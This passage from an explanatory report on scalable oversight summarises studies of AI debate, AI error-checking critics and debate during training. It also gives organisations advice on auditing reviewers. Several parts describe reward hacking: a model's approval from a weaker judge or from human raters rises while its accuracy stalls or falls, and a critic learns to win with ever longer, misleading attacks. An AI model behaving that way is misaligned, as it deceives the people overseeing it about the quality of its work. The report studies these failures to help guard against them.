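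When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

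The most recent results are promising but less certain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person either read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

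The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, it probably had only about 92 people, so its final score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores after debate and after consultancy could also be due to chance.

Combining several people's answers gave the best result. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In another experiment, where people discussed the debates, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Separate votes preserve some of the independence that makes a second reviewer useful, whereas discussion can spread one person's mistake to the others.

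In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the AI debate both verdicts were less accurate than people who saw only the quotations. Each side made its case once and could not reply to the other. The raters could also search the web, so the arguments may have told them little they couldn't find themselves. Debate may help most when judges have few other sources of evidence and the debaters can reply to each other.

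In all of these studies, one debater had the right answer to defend, but in ordinary use every answer an AI considers may be wrong. An opponent with the same gap in its knowledge as the AI may also attack a sound part of the answer and overlook the real mistake. The experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that arguing for the truth is too fragile an advantage to guarantee a win.

#### Critiques that point to errors

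A critic can also point to a specific mistake for a person to confirm. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, or 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of another 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

If a checker with those rates examined all 10,000 outputs in the first example, a person would review about 720 flagged outputs instead of 4,000. If the person confirmed every real error among them, 400 errors would get through instead of 800. The person might also become less careful with outputs the checker hadn't flagged, as people did with unmarked mammograms. And if the checker had the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the outputs, it would find fewer than 60% of the errors.

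Pairing a person with a good AI critic doesn't necessarily improve the results. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model for finding mistakes in AI answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

#### Debate during training

Debate might also stop training from rewarding convincing mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval rose during training while the model's accuracy eventually fell. When the model also had to act as a critic and attack its own solutions, the judge remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when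 the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

The judge was an AI, so the experiment does not show that debate would protect human raters. Critics can also learn to mislead. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for complicated objections.

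### Design features the evidence favours

An organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know what share of errors they catch. If a reviewer finds 200 errors, that could be nearly all of them or, as in the first example, only a fifth. The organisation can estimate the share by planting known errors or auditing random samples, and should use the result to decide how much to rely on the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors may be acceptable for film recommendations, but should not be the only safeguard on an agent that can delete customer records.

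Outcome audits are especially useful when people's ratings train a model, because approval can rise for reasons other than accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while the programs' accuracy hardly improved, so a developer who saw only the ratings would have thought the model had improved. The audit needs a stronger test than the raters used. People in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark averaged 34. A developer who reads a few answers and finds them convincing may make the same mistakes as the raters.

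Reviewers should also form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, at least in some cases. This gives them something to compare with the advice, and it lets the organisation measure how accurate they are without it. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance is mixed, and it does little for reviewers who would only be guessing. Answering a yes-or-no question first takes little time, but writing a 50-page report before reviewing the AI's version would defeat the purpose of using the AI. In long tasks, reviewers could instead decide beforehand what a correct answer must contain, which might help them notice omissions. Second reviewers can record their decision before they see the first reviewer's.

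The amount of checking should not depend on how much the reviewer trusts the AI, because people tend to check less as their trust grows. An organisation can check outputs at random, require a check whenever a mistake would be serious, and pause an agent when its reviewers have more requests than they can handle. It can also add protections that work without anyone's attention, such as automatic tests, limited permissions and backups. If an agent asks to delete a folder and a tired user approves the request without reading it, the user can still recover the files from a backup.
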